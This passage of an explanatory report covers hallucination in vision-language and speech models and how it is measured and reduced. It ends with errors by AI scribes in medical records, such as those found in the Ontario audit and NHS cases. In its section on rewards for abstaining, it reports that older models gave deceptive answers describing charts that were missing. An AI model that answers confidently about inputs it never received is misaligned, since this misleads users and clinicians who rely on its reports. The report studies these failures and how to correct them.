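The guarantee assumes that the marked claims and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order does not matter. If a hospital sets the cut-off with scans from one machine and then applies it to scans from another, the guarantee may no longer hold. Xu and colleagues also show that a developer can break it by accident. They let the model zoom in on parts of the picture when it was uncertain, which raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones, so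 too many false claims passed the old cut-off in almost every trial. Resetting the cut-off with the new scores restored the guarantee.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the whole stream of claims, not to each kind of claim. For example, even if only 5% of all claims are false, 30% of those about a rare disease could be.

### VL-Calibration: seeing and reasoning

A single confidence level does not show whether the doubt concerns perception or reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to describe the picture and state a visual confidence V, then to reason and state a reasoning confidence R. They combine the two with the harmonic mean:

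C = 2VR / (V + R)

This stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If V is 0.9 and R is 0.3, C is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

The training uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = a × correct − b × (C − correct)² − c × (V − S)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a, b and c are weights. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a Brier penalty, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81b at C = 0.9 but only 0.04b at C = 0.2. The third is meant to keep the visual confidence calibrated.

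Nobody had labelled whether the models' descriptions were right, so Xiao and colleagues estimated visual certainty from the model itself. Visual certainty is high if the model's predictions change a lot when 80% of the picture is hidden and if those predictions put little probability on alternatives. The training penalises words with low visual certainty more heavily in poor answers. The estimate identified bad descriptions only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 when Gemini 3 Pro judged which descriptions were bad.

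The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, most of which test mathematics or other visual reasoning. "Best earlier method" is the strongest existing method that Xiao and colleagues tried on the same models.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Best earlier method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
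| Best earlier method | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Asking for two numbers instead of one made almost no difference by itself, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.164 against 0.167 for the 4B model. The improvement came from the extra training signals about the picture. On MMMU-Pro, the same model still had an ECE of 0.335.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the pictures from a set of mathematics problems. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell only from 93% to 70%, which is consistent with the Stanford Mirage study, where models confidently described missing images. After the training, removing the pictures lowered the model's average confidence from 83% to 22%.

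### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

Five months later, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written. They kept the picture and question the same but replaced the model's description of the picture, its reasoning or its answer with a different version. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible confidence levels shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a shift of 0.1 or less as close to none. The table shows how often the shift was that small for the 4B model on four mathematics benchmarks.

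| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The training made confidence less sensitive to the text it was supposed to assess. The trained 8B model had a respectable ECE of 0.08, but when Yang and colleagues hid all of the text, its average confidence over ten benchmarks rose by about 0.02. Before the training, hiding the text had lowered average confidence by 0.08. Confidence also did not reliably fall after the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

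Yang and colleagues infer that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question. For example, a model that gets 90% of simple counting problems right and states 90% confidence on all of them would be calibrated, but it would still state 90% when it counts two cups as three.

The confidence score can still be useful. The picture stayed available throughout these tests, so a model could base its confidence on the picture and the question without using its written reasoning. The trained model seems to do this to some extent, because its confidence fell sharply when Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures. Its higher AUROC also shows that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before training, perhaps because it recognises difficult questions.

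A stated confidence of "90%" still doesn't mean that the model has checked its working. A company whose questions differ from the training problems needs to measure calibration again, because the success rates the model has learned may not apply to them. The evidence so far comes from small open models, mainly on mathematics, and larger models may behave differently.

### Do models act on their confidence?

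Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They asked four language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. All the questions were text, so the results may not carry over to images.

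GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. Its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, researchers calculated the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's internal activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it, which is strong evidence that confidence drives abstention. But accuracy on the answered questions differed little, at 59% with low confidence and 54% with high confidence, so the extra abstentions removed many right answers along with the wrong ones.

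The study also compared stated confidence with token probabilities calibrated by temperature scaling.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

The high ECE of stated confidence is easy to correct. When Kumaran and colleagues converted each stated level to the accuracy it had corresponded to on other questions, the ECE fell to 0.032 or less for every model. The AUROC stayed the same, because answers with the same stated confidence still received the same score. Stated confidence also helped to predict when the models would abstain, beyond what the token probabilities could explain, so abstentions partly follow stated confidence even though it hardly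 separates right answers from wrong ones.

### When only the text is available

Outsiders cannot see the token probabilities of many commercial models, let alone their activations. Wang and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities for the Gemini models, and Zong and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5 mini. Without this access, outsiders cannot use probes, temperature scaling of token probabilities, or the exact form of the blank-image score.

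Users can still ask the model for a confidence level, or sample several answers and compare them. Farquhar and colleagues provide a version of semantic entropy that only counts answers, and it performed about as well as the full version. Conformal prediction can then set a cut-off on either measure if there are enough cases with known answers. Users can also repeat the question without the picture. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the picture.

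Repeated sampling is the best supported of these options, but it multiplies the computation required and can miss uncertainty, as when a model labelled the bag in the earlier example "pouch" every time.

### Errors that look like right answers

All these methods infer uncertainty from the model's own behaviour, so they miss errors when the model behaves just as it does when it is right. A model that learned a common misconception in training may give the same wrong answer ten times, each time with high probability, and its semantic entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover such consistent errors. It detects arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. Kim and colleagues use that word differently.

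Comparing a model's output for an image with its output for a blank one can expose a consistent error that comes from a language prior, but not one that comes from misreading the picture. If a model always mistakes a certain white bowl for a kettle, seeing the picture raises the probability it assigns to "kettle". A probe might catch the error if its training data included similar mistakes. Conformal prediction can limit how often such errors are accepted, but it cannot identify which particular answers are wrong.

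On Ferdous's darkest photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B identified only 22% of the dishes, slightly below the rate expected from random guessing. Its average stated confidence was still 87%, and its average token probability had fallen by less than six percentage points. Neither measure could reliably distinguish its few right answers from its wrong ones. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model receives the image, since a simple program can measure brightness without relying on the model's confidence.

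## What reduces hallucination, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by changing how a model is trained, how it picks each word, or how its internal calculations run, or by correcting an answer after the model has written it. A company that cannot change the model can still change the software around it. Each remedy has a drawback, and some lower the error rate partly by making the model describe less or refuse more often.

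### Training on corrected descriptions

Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Suppose a model captions our kitchen as "a toaster and a silver kettle", and someone corrects this to "a toaster and a white bowl". Developers then train on both versions. In a common method, direct preference optimisation, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)]).

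- p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities for the corrected and the faulty caption.
- q₁ and q₂ are the same probabilities before this training.
- β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles p₁ and halves p₂, and β is 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can also fall while both captions become less likely, as long as the probability of the faulty one falls by a larger factor.

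Yu, Yao and colleagues used such corrections in *RLHF-V* (2023), giving extra weight to the words that people had changed. About 1,400 corrected examples cut the hallucination rate of an open model from that year by 34.8%. The main expense is paying people to write the corrections. Developers also need to check for lost detail, because a model can hallucinate less simply by describing less, such as by writing only "a kitchen" without mentioning the objects in it.

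Specialised images may need their own training data. In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about satellite and aerial images. One model took a greyscale image for a colour one and then mistook farmland for buildings, an error that training on everyday photographs would probably not correct. The researchers wrote 30,000 question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning, and also tried correcting word scores and adding instructions to the prompt. The share of answers free of hallucination rose by up to 21.63 percentage points across the models and methods tested. Their automatic checker can only be used for testing, not for monitoring a system in use, because it needs the true answer for comparison.

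### Points for "I don't know"

Developers can also reward a model for abstaining, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 to report missing images. GPT-5 then gave far fewer deceptive answers about missing charts than the older o3.

The I-CALM prompt offers similar rewards without training. Zong and colleagues told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer only if 2p − 1 > 0.4, or p > 0.7. The prompt cut the error rate of GPT-5 mini's answers by about a third, but the model answered only slightly more than half of the questions.

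The same instruction can affect models very differently. In a test that used only text questions, models were told simply to say "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini still answered 29% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%, but the small open model Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. A company that switches models therefore has to test its prompt again.

### Comparing a clear picture with a blurred one

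Contrastive decoding changes how the software picks each word. In the version for images, the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the real picture and once with a blurred or noisy copy. A word that scores well even with the blurred copy probably owes its score to language priors. Cheng and colleagues give the formula as

new score = (1 + α) × score with the clear picture − α × score with the blurred picture,

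where α sets the strength of the correction. Take two candidate words, invented scores and α = 1.

| Word | Clear picture | Blurred picture | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.9 = 3.1 |
| bowl | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2 × 2.8 − 1.5 = 4.1 |

Before the correction, "kettle" has a probability of 55% and "bowl" 45%. Afterwards "kettle" drops to 27%, and the software writes "bowl".

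The subtraction can also favor nonsensical words. If "anvil" scored −1 with the clear picture and −6.5 with the blurred one, its new score would be 4.5, the highest of the three. The method therefore keeps only words that are reasonably probable with the clear picture, which rules out "anvil".

Contrastive decoding needs no training, but the model has to process two pictures, which roughly doubles the time per word. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, it raised accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions from 81.4% to 84.7%. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 52.8% to 51.6%.

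### Turning down the text inside the model

Causal Route Gating, which Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, intervenes earlier. As described above, it estimates how much the image part and the text part of each attention head raise or lower the score of the next word. It then looks for heads in which the two parts disagree, and ranks those heads by

image share = |image effect| / (|image effect| + |text effect|).

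Suppose that in one head the image lowers the score of "kettle" by 0.4 and the text raises it by 1.6. The image share is 0.4/2.0, or 20%. In the heads with the lowest image shares, the method multiplies the text part by a number between 0 and 0.5. With 0.25, the text would raise the score by only about 0.4, which cancels the effect of the image. If the image supports the word and the text opposes it, the method uses a milder factor between 0.5 and 1. It never weakens the image part.

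The model calculates each word once to estimate the effects and again with the text given less weight. The table compares the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. HALC, another contrastive method, compares different crops of the picture.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Accuracy on POPE | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 81.4% | 61 ms |
| Contrastive decoding | 51.6% | 84.7% | 123 ms |
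| HALC | 39.7% | 86.3% | 399 ms |
| Causal Route Gating | 34.2% | 87.7% | 139 ms |

Captions produced with gating mentioned 77.8% of the objects that were present, compared with 77.3% without it, so the gain did not come from vaguer captions. But a third of the captions still mentioned an object that was not in the image. Cheng and colleagues chose the number of heads and the strength of the correction separately for each benchmark, so a developer who uses one setting for everything may see a smaller improvement.

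Gating works only if the model has extracted the right information from the picture. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a pink banana that the encoder represents as yellow. The image and text then agree on the wrong colour, so the method finds no conflict to correct. When the picture is blurred, gating makes the model more cautious, so users may lose some correct guesses as well as wrong ones.

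The caption results come from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, both released in 2023. For newer and larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters, the researchers report only accuracy on POPE, which rose by about six percentage points. They did not test any leading commercial models, and customers of those models could not use the method because it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

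### Checking the finished answer

A second tool can check an answer before the user sees it. Yin, Fu and colleagues published an early example, *Woodpecker*, in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the objects that the answer mentions, such as a toaster and a kettle.
2. It turns them into questions, such as "Is there a kettle?" and "What colour is the toaster?"
3. An object detector looks for each object and counts it, while a separate vision-language model answers questions about colours and other attributes.
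4. The software writes the findings down as a list of statements about the picture.
5. The language model corrects the original answer to match the list.

On POPE, this raised the accuracy of two open models from 2023 by about 31 and 24 percentage points. Both models were weak and had far more errors to correct than a current model would. If the detector is wrong, it may also delete a real object from a correct answer. Each additional model also takes time, a drawback that Zhou and colleagues mention for Co-LLaVA, which uses one model to correct another's reading of satellite images.

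Retrieval corrects factual errors by searching a trusted collection, such as an encyclopaedia or a hospital's guidelines, and adding the passages it finds to the prompt. If a model recognises the Louvre, a passage about the museum can stop it from placing the building in Lyon. But if the model mistakes the Louvre for another palace, the search will return accurate facts about the wrong building. Retrieval also cannot show whether a user's kitchen has a kettle, since no reference work records that.

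### Speech recognition: steering Whisper

Speech recognition offers a clearer test, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. Whisper is an old model, but Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large-v3 version in 2026, so reducing its hallucinations still matters.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, changed the numbers that Whisper's encoder produces, called activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list with few active entries. For Whisper large-v3, it turns 1,280 numbers into 10,240, of which only 50 are active at a time. Each entry is then easier to link to a single property of the sound.

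The researchers trained a classifier on non-speech clips to separate those that Whisper accepted as speech from those it rejected. They picked the entries that contributed most to this decision, 25 for Whisper small and 10 for large-v3. During transcription they shifted each of them:

new value = old value ± α × average value

The sign is minus for entries linked to invented text and plus for those linked to correct rejection. An entry with an average value of 0.2 moves by 0.6 when α is 3. The software then converts the long list back into ordinary activations and continues the transcription.

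| | Small, before | Small, after | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips accepted as speech | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 27.33% |
| Word errors, difficult English recordings | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 7.58% |
| Character errors, Mandarin recordings | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 66.24% |

Aparin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on speech as small, which is fair for the small model in English. But large-v3 made nearly twice as many word errors as before, and both models became useless for Mandarin, probably because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. In English, steering large-v3 at one layer instead of two would be a better trade-off because it still cut the acceptance rate to 29.03%, with 4.87% word errors.

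The first row of the table counts clips that passed Whisper's own filters. Some of the 26,963 test clips were labelled as speech, music or human sounds, so a few of the accepted clips may have contained real words.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (September 2026) compares several remedies on the same recordings. Its own method, projection, finds the directions in which the decoder's activations differ between noise that produces text and noise that Whisper correctly leaves blank, then removes their components along those directions. The "gated" version does this only if Whisper gives at least a 5% probability that a clip contains no speech. The table shows results for Whisper large-v3. The first column of figures is the average over three collections of non-speech sounds, and the other two cover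 clear audiobook readings.

| Method | Noise clips with invented text | Word errors | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Stricter no-speech threshold | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| Filter for known phrases | 44.1% | not given | not given |
| Silence detection | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

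For most users, silence detection looks like a better choice than gated projection. A separate program finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and passes only those to Whisper. This removed nearly as much invented text as gated projection did and lost none of the real speech. The researchers favour gated projection because it needs no second model.

But audiobook readers speak clearly, so the 0% may not hold for a patient who mumbles. Detectors also let noise through. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Silero, a widely used detector, judged only 61% of clips correctly in a collection of environmental sounds.

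The phrase filter removes stock phrases that the model invents, such as "thank you for watching", but it had little effect in this comparison. Zolkepli compiled a much longer list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, but only 54% of large-v3's outputs on recordings without a voice exactly matched a phrase on the list. About a fifth of the outputs on recordings with speech also matched one, so a filter could also delete things people really said.

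### Fine-tuning Whisper

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so its effect remains when other software runs the model. This matters because vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lacks the settings for Whisper's own filters, according to Zolkepli.

The obvious material for training Whisper not to invent text is noise paired with an empty transcript. Wang and colleagues first looked for the parts of its decoder that cause the problem. Switching off three of the 20 attention heads in each layer together reduced the share of noise clips with invented text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised word errors on clear English recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%. They then switched the three heads back on and trained only those, on 105 hours of noise. This reduced invented text to 15.51% of clips, with 2.19% word errors. Training the whole decoder on the noise reduced invented text to 0.01% of clips,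 but the word error rate on real speech reached 100%. They did not test other languages.

Zolkepli found that training on noise alone can cause a model to write nothing even when someone is speaking. One public version of Whisper, trained partly on noise, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips but recovered just 41% of phrases that someone actually said. To fix this, he added synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, so that the model learns to transcribe "thank you for watching" when someone says it, but not to write it over music.

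Adding these recordings to the training data reduced invented text on real audio without voices in 31 of 33 pairs of training runs, and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether they included the recordings. The table shows the best model.

| | Large-v3 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Words written for silent clips | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words written for real audio without voices | 99.9% | 47.8% |
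| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word errors, English | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Character errors, average of 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

Only 42 clips were silent, so 2.4% is a single clip. The 47.8% is a better guide to noisy recordings, and it is still high. The last row shows why an English test is not enough for a product sold in other countries.

These studies cannot be ranked by their headline figures. For the same model and city-sound dataset, they report hallucination rates before mitigation of 99.97%, 95.98% and 76.08%, because they use different filters and count different things as hallucinations.

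Newer speech recognisers also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own system and four others, including Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, on 1,000 difficult noise clips. The other four produced text for 25.2% to 35.5% of the clips, and theirs did so for 4.5%. Their system learns during training to predict the pitch of the voice. Where this fails, as it does for whispers and noise, the language model gives the sound less weight. The system also made fewer errors on whispered speech than the others, so its lower rate on noise did not come from ignoring faint voices. The method requires a new round of training on thousands of hours of sound, which only a provider could undertake.

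### Safeguards around the model

The simplest protection against a mirage is for the software to check, before calling the model, that the file is not empty, opens as an image and is included in the request. If any check fails, the software can show a fixed message such as "Please upload the photograph again". Counting attachments is not enough, since the line "Number of attachments: 1" made chat apps describe absent images more often in the Stanford tests. A hospital should also compare the patient number in the image file with the one on the request, because another patient's scan would pass all the other checks.

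These checks do not show whether the model uses an image it has received. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing its answers with and without the image. One pair of answers is weak evidence, because even a model that reads every scan perfectly could guess the same yes or no without seeing it. A company can instead rerun 200 past cases without the images and count how many answers change. This takes 200 additional requests, which is practical before a launch and after each model update.

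A companion study on cardiac diagnosis reportedly reduced the mirage rate to zero, but that result is unconfirmed. A zero rate would also mean little by itself, because a system that refused every request would achieve it too. Buyers would need to know how many cases the test included and how often the system rejected scans it had actually received.

Software can also send doubtful cases to a person, but this helps only if the reviewer has the time and the means to find the error. The projection study recommends flagging uncertain stretches of a recording for review instead of deleting them. The workload depends on what counts as uncertain. Given 1,000 clips of clear speech and 1,000 of noise, gated projection would reject about 29 of the speech clips and 959 of the noise clips at the rates in the table. A reviewer who checked every rejected clip would listen to 988 clips to recover 29. Flagging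 only clips close to the threshold would take far less work, but it would miss some of the speech.

Reviewers also need the original recording or image. Time stamps in a transcript let them find and replay a doubtful sentence quickly. An AI-enhanced photograph should be a separate file, so that nobody mistakes its invented details for those of the original. Storage is cheap, but recordings of patients or witnesses must be kept confidential and stored securely.

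### What providers and deployers can do now

A provider controls training, so it can include examples with missing, unrelated or unreadable inputs and reward the model for reporting the problem. It should publish the drawbacks along with the gains, including how many valid images the model refuses, how much real speech it drops, and how the results differ by language. Giving customers access to token probabilities would also let them set their own thresholds for review.

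A deployer that rents a model cannot train it and usually cannot access its activations. For an app that assesses photographs of moles, the deployer could start with the file check and a simple test for blur and darkness before running the model. Instructing the model to ask for a better photograph is also worth trying, provided the deployer measures how many good photographs the model then rejects. For dictation, the deployer could put a silence detector in front of the speech recogniser and test the detector on its own recordings, including quiet speakers and every language its customers use.

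Providers sometimes replace the model behind a service, and a prompt or threshold that worked with the old one may fail with the new one. Deployers should therefore keep a set of test cases with known answers, including some with no picture or no speech, and rerun it whenever the model changes.

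## What happens when speech is turned into official records?

Doctors and police officers increasingly use software that drafts official records from conversations. The first step is usually speech recognition, which can add sentences that nobody said. Most of the public evidence on this problem concerns OpenAI's Whisper model. An invented sentence can do more harm in a medical record than in video subtitles because it can influence treatment years later.

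### Sentences over silence

When a recording contains little or no speech, Whisper's language model relies on patterns from its training text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others credited the subtitles to the Amara.org community. The researchers trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. Subtitles often end with a credit or a farewell while only music is playing, so the model probably learned to write one when nobody speaks.

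The same researchers took short spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after them. With one second of added sound, they detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the recordings. With 30 seconds, they detected hallucinations in 44.5%, and most were fragments that Whisper repeated over and over. A doctor may well stop talking for that long while listening to a patient's chest.

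Whisper has a built-in filter that discards the text when the model estimates a probability above 60% that nobody is speaking. But the decoder that writes the text also makes this estimate. The 47.2% average given earlier for the original large-v3 includes the effect of this filter. Across the three collections of everyday sounds in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the rate ranged from 21% to 76%. Zolkepli found words in the transcripts of 89.9% of 1,168 clips of sounds other than music or silence.

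These figures come from recordings without speech, so they don't measure how often Whisper invents text in ordinary conversation. The best-known estimate of that rate is older and much lower. As Zolkepli recounts, Koenecke and co-authors (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made false associations. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, so the error most often affected people who already had trouble making themselves understood.

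Transcription errors also depend on recording quality. Zolkepli searched existing speech collections for obvious failures, such as a word repeated six times or text where a speech detector found no voice. These appeared in 2.94% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, but in only 0.01% of clips from a carefully prepared collection. Recordings from a device on a doctor's desk are more like the meeting recordings.

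### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually judge speech recognisers by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent recording. In a long recording, a short invented passage barely changes it. If the recogniser adds a ten-word sentence about a drug to a 2,000-word consultation, the word error rate rises by half a percentage point.

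The measure also gives every word the same weight. If a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash" and the recogniser drops "don't", the finding is reversed, but the error rate for a 2,000-word conversation rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Leaving out 40 harmless "ums" would add 2 points.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how much this matters. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each version, and a language model, Qwen3, turned the transcripts into structured notes, with the same settings throughout. GPT-5.2 scored the notes from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. Notes that scored 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, for example because they contained a wrong number or left out a warning sign.

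| Recording | Word error rate | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 13.60% |
| Mild ambient noise | 17.25% | 27.21% |
| Loud ambient noise | 20.63% | 40.44% |
| Medium background speech | 30.00% | 78.68% |
| Loud background speech | 54.68% | 91.54% |

Mild ambient noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, yet the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. In one noisy recording, "two hours" of pain became "two days". In another, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb became three or four steps.

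Medium ambient noise produced slightly fewer unsafe notes than mild noise, so much depends on which words the noise covers. Because the system was a research prototype and another model did the scoring, the exact rates may not apply to commercial products. The comparison still shows that a buyer can't infer a note's safety from its transcript's word error rate.

### The second stage: from transcript to note

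An AI scribe works in the same two stages. It transcribes the consultation, and a language model then condenses the transcript into a note with headings such as history, examination and plan. Transcription can lose, swap or invent words. Summarizing can leave out something important, state a guess as fact or put information under the wrong heading. Errors can also enter before either stage. Rabotin (2026) reports that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated English and Spanish consultations.

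In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some had been recorded by other researchers and some they wrote themselves, but none involved a real patient of theirs. Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. In one case, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note put the patient's description of a rash under the examination heading, as if the doctor had seen it. In another consultation, two scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. One of the three scribes received written transcripts instead of sound, so its errors can't be due to mishearing.

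To count the errors, Fox and colleagues used a language model to search all 565 notes for possible mistakes. They then used two models from different companies to challenge each mistake that seemed important, and a third to settle disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible mistakes, 618 remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them. The figure was 24.8% without invented patient identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might avoid.

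This rate depends heavily on the instructions given to the reviewing models. On a sample of the notes, the models confirmed 9.3% of the candidate errors when told to refute whatever they could, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors but also judged all nine rejected candidates in the same sample to be genuine, so the strict count probably misses real errors.

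Differences in standards may also explain why earlier studies disagree. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in four studies with human reviewers, but only 23.1% in this one. The shares of notes with omissions are closer, at 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% in a study where physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

### The Ontario audit

Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI scribes before doctors could buy them through a provincial scheme. It sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) lists what they found in the notes from the 20 approved products.

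| Error | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed details of mental health problems in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

All 20 made at least one kind of error. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. One invented finding was "no masses found", which could reassure a later doctor that someone had looked for a tumour.

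The accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of the 530 points in the final scoring, or about 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. Products needed 371 points for approval, but there was no minimum score for accuracy, so a product that scored zero for accuracy could still have scored up to 510 overall. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. In this round, the vendors produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

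The audit shows that products reached doctors after evaluators had seen them make serious mistakes. These errors arose in testing, so they do not show that any patient received the wrong drug. The 60% figure is the share of products that got the drug wrong at least once, not how often scribes make the mistake. The purchasing scheme began in April 2025, so the tests were more than a year old when the audit appeared, and newer versions may do better.

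### Scribes compared with clinicians

Clinicians also make mistakes in notes, so AI scribes' error rates are more informative when compared with theirs. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a comparison of note quality published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation without being told who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. According to TechTarget, the recordings included background noise, speech muffled by masks and speakers whose first language was not English.

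Five visits are a small sample, and clinicians who know they are taking part in a study may write better notes than they would at the end of a long day. The rating scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two ratings of the same note was only 0.07. Averaging the scores of thirty raters reduces some of that disagreement, but it doesn't correct for any shared dislike of scribes' writing style.

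Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The study relied on a single yes-or-no judgement per note, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate this gap, and clinicians also did better in the Annals study.

### Errors that patients found

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes errors that reached patients' records, based on cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a frightening diagnosis. Another scribe replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to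 keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the case of a woman in Australia who had surgery for kidney stones. She read in a specialist's letter that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared the letter would damage her case. The specialist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not work out exactly how the claim had got there.

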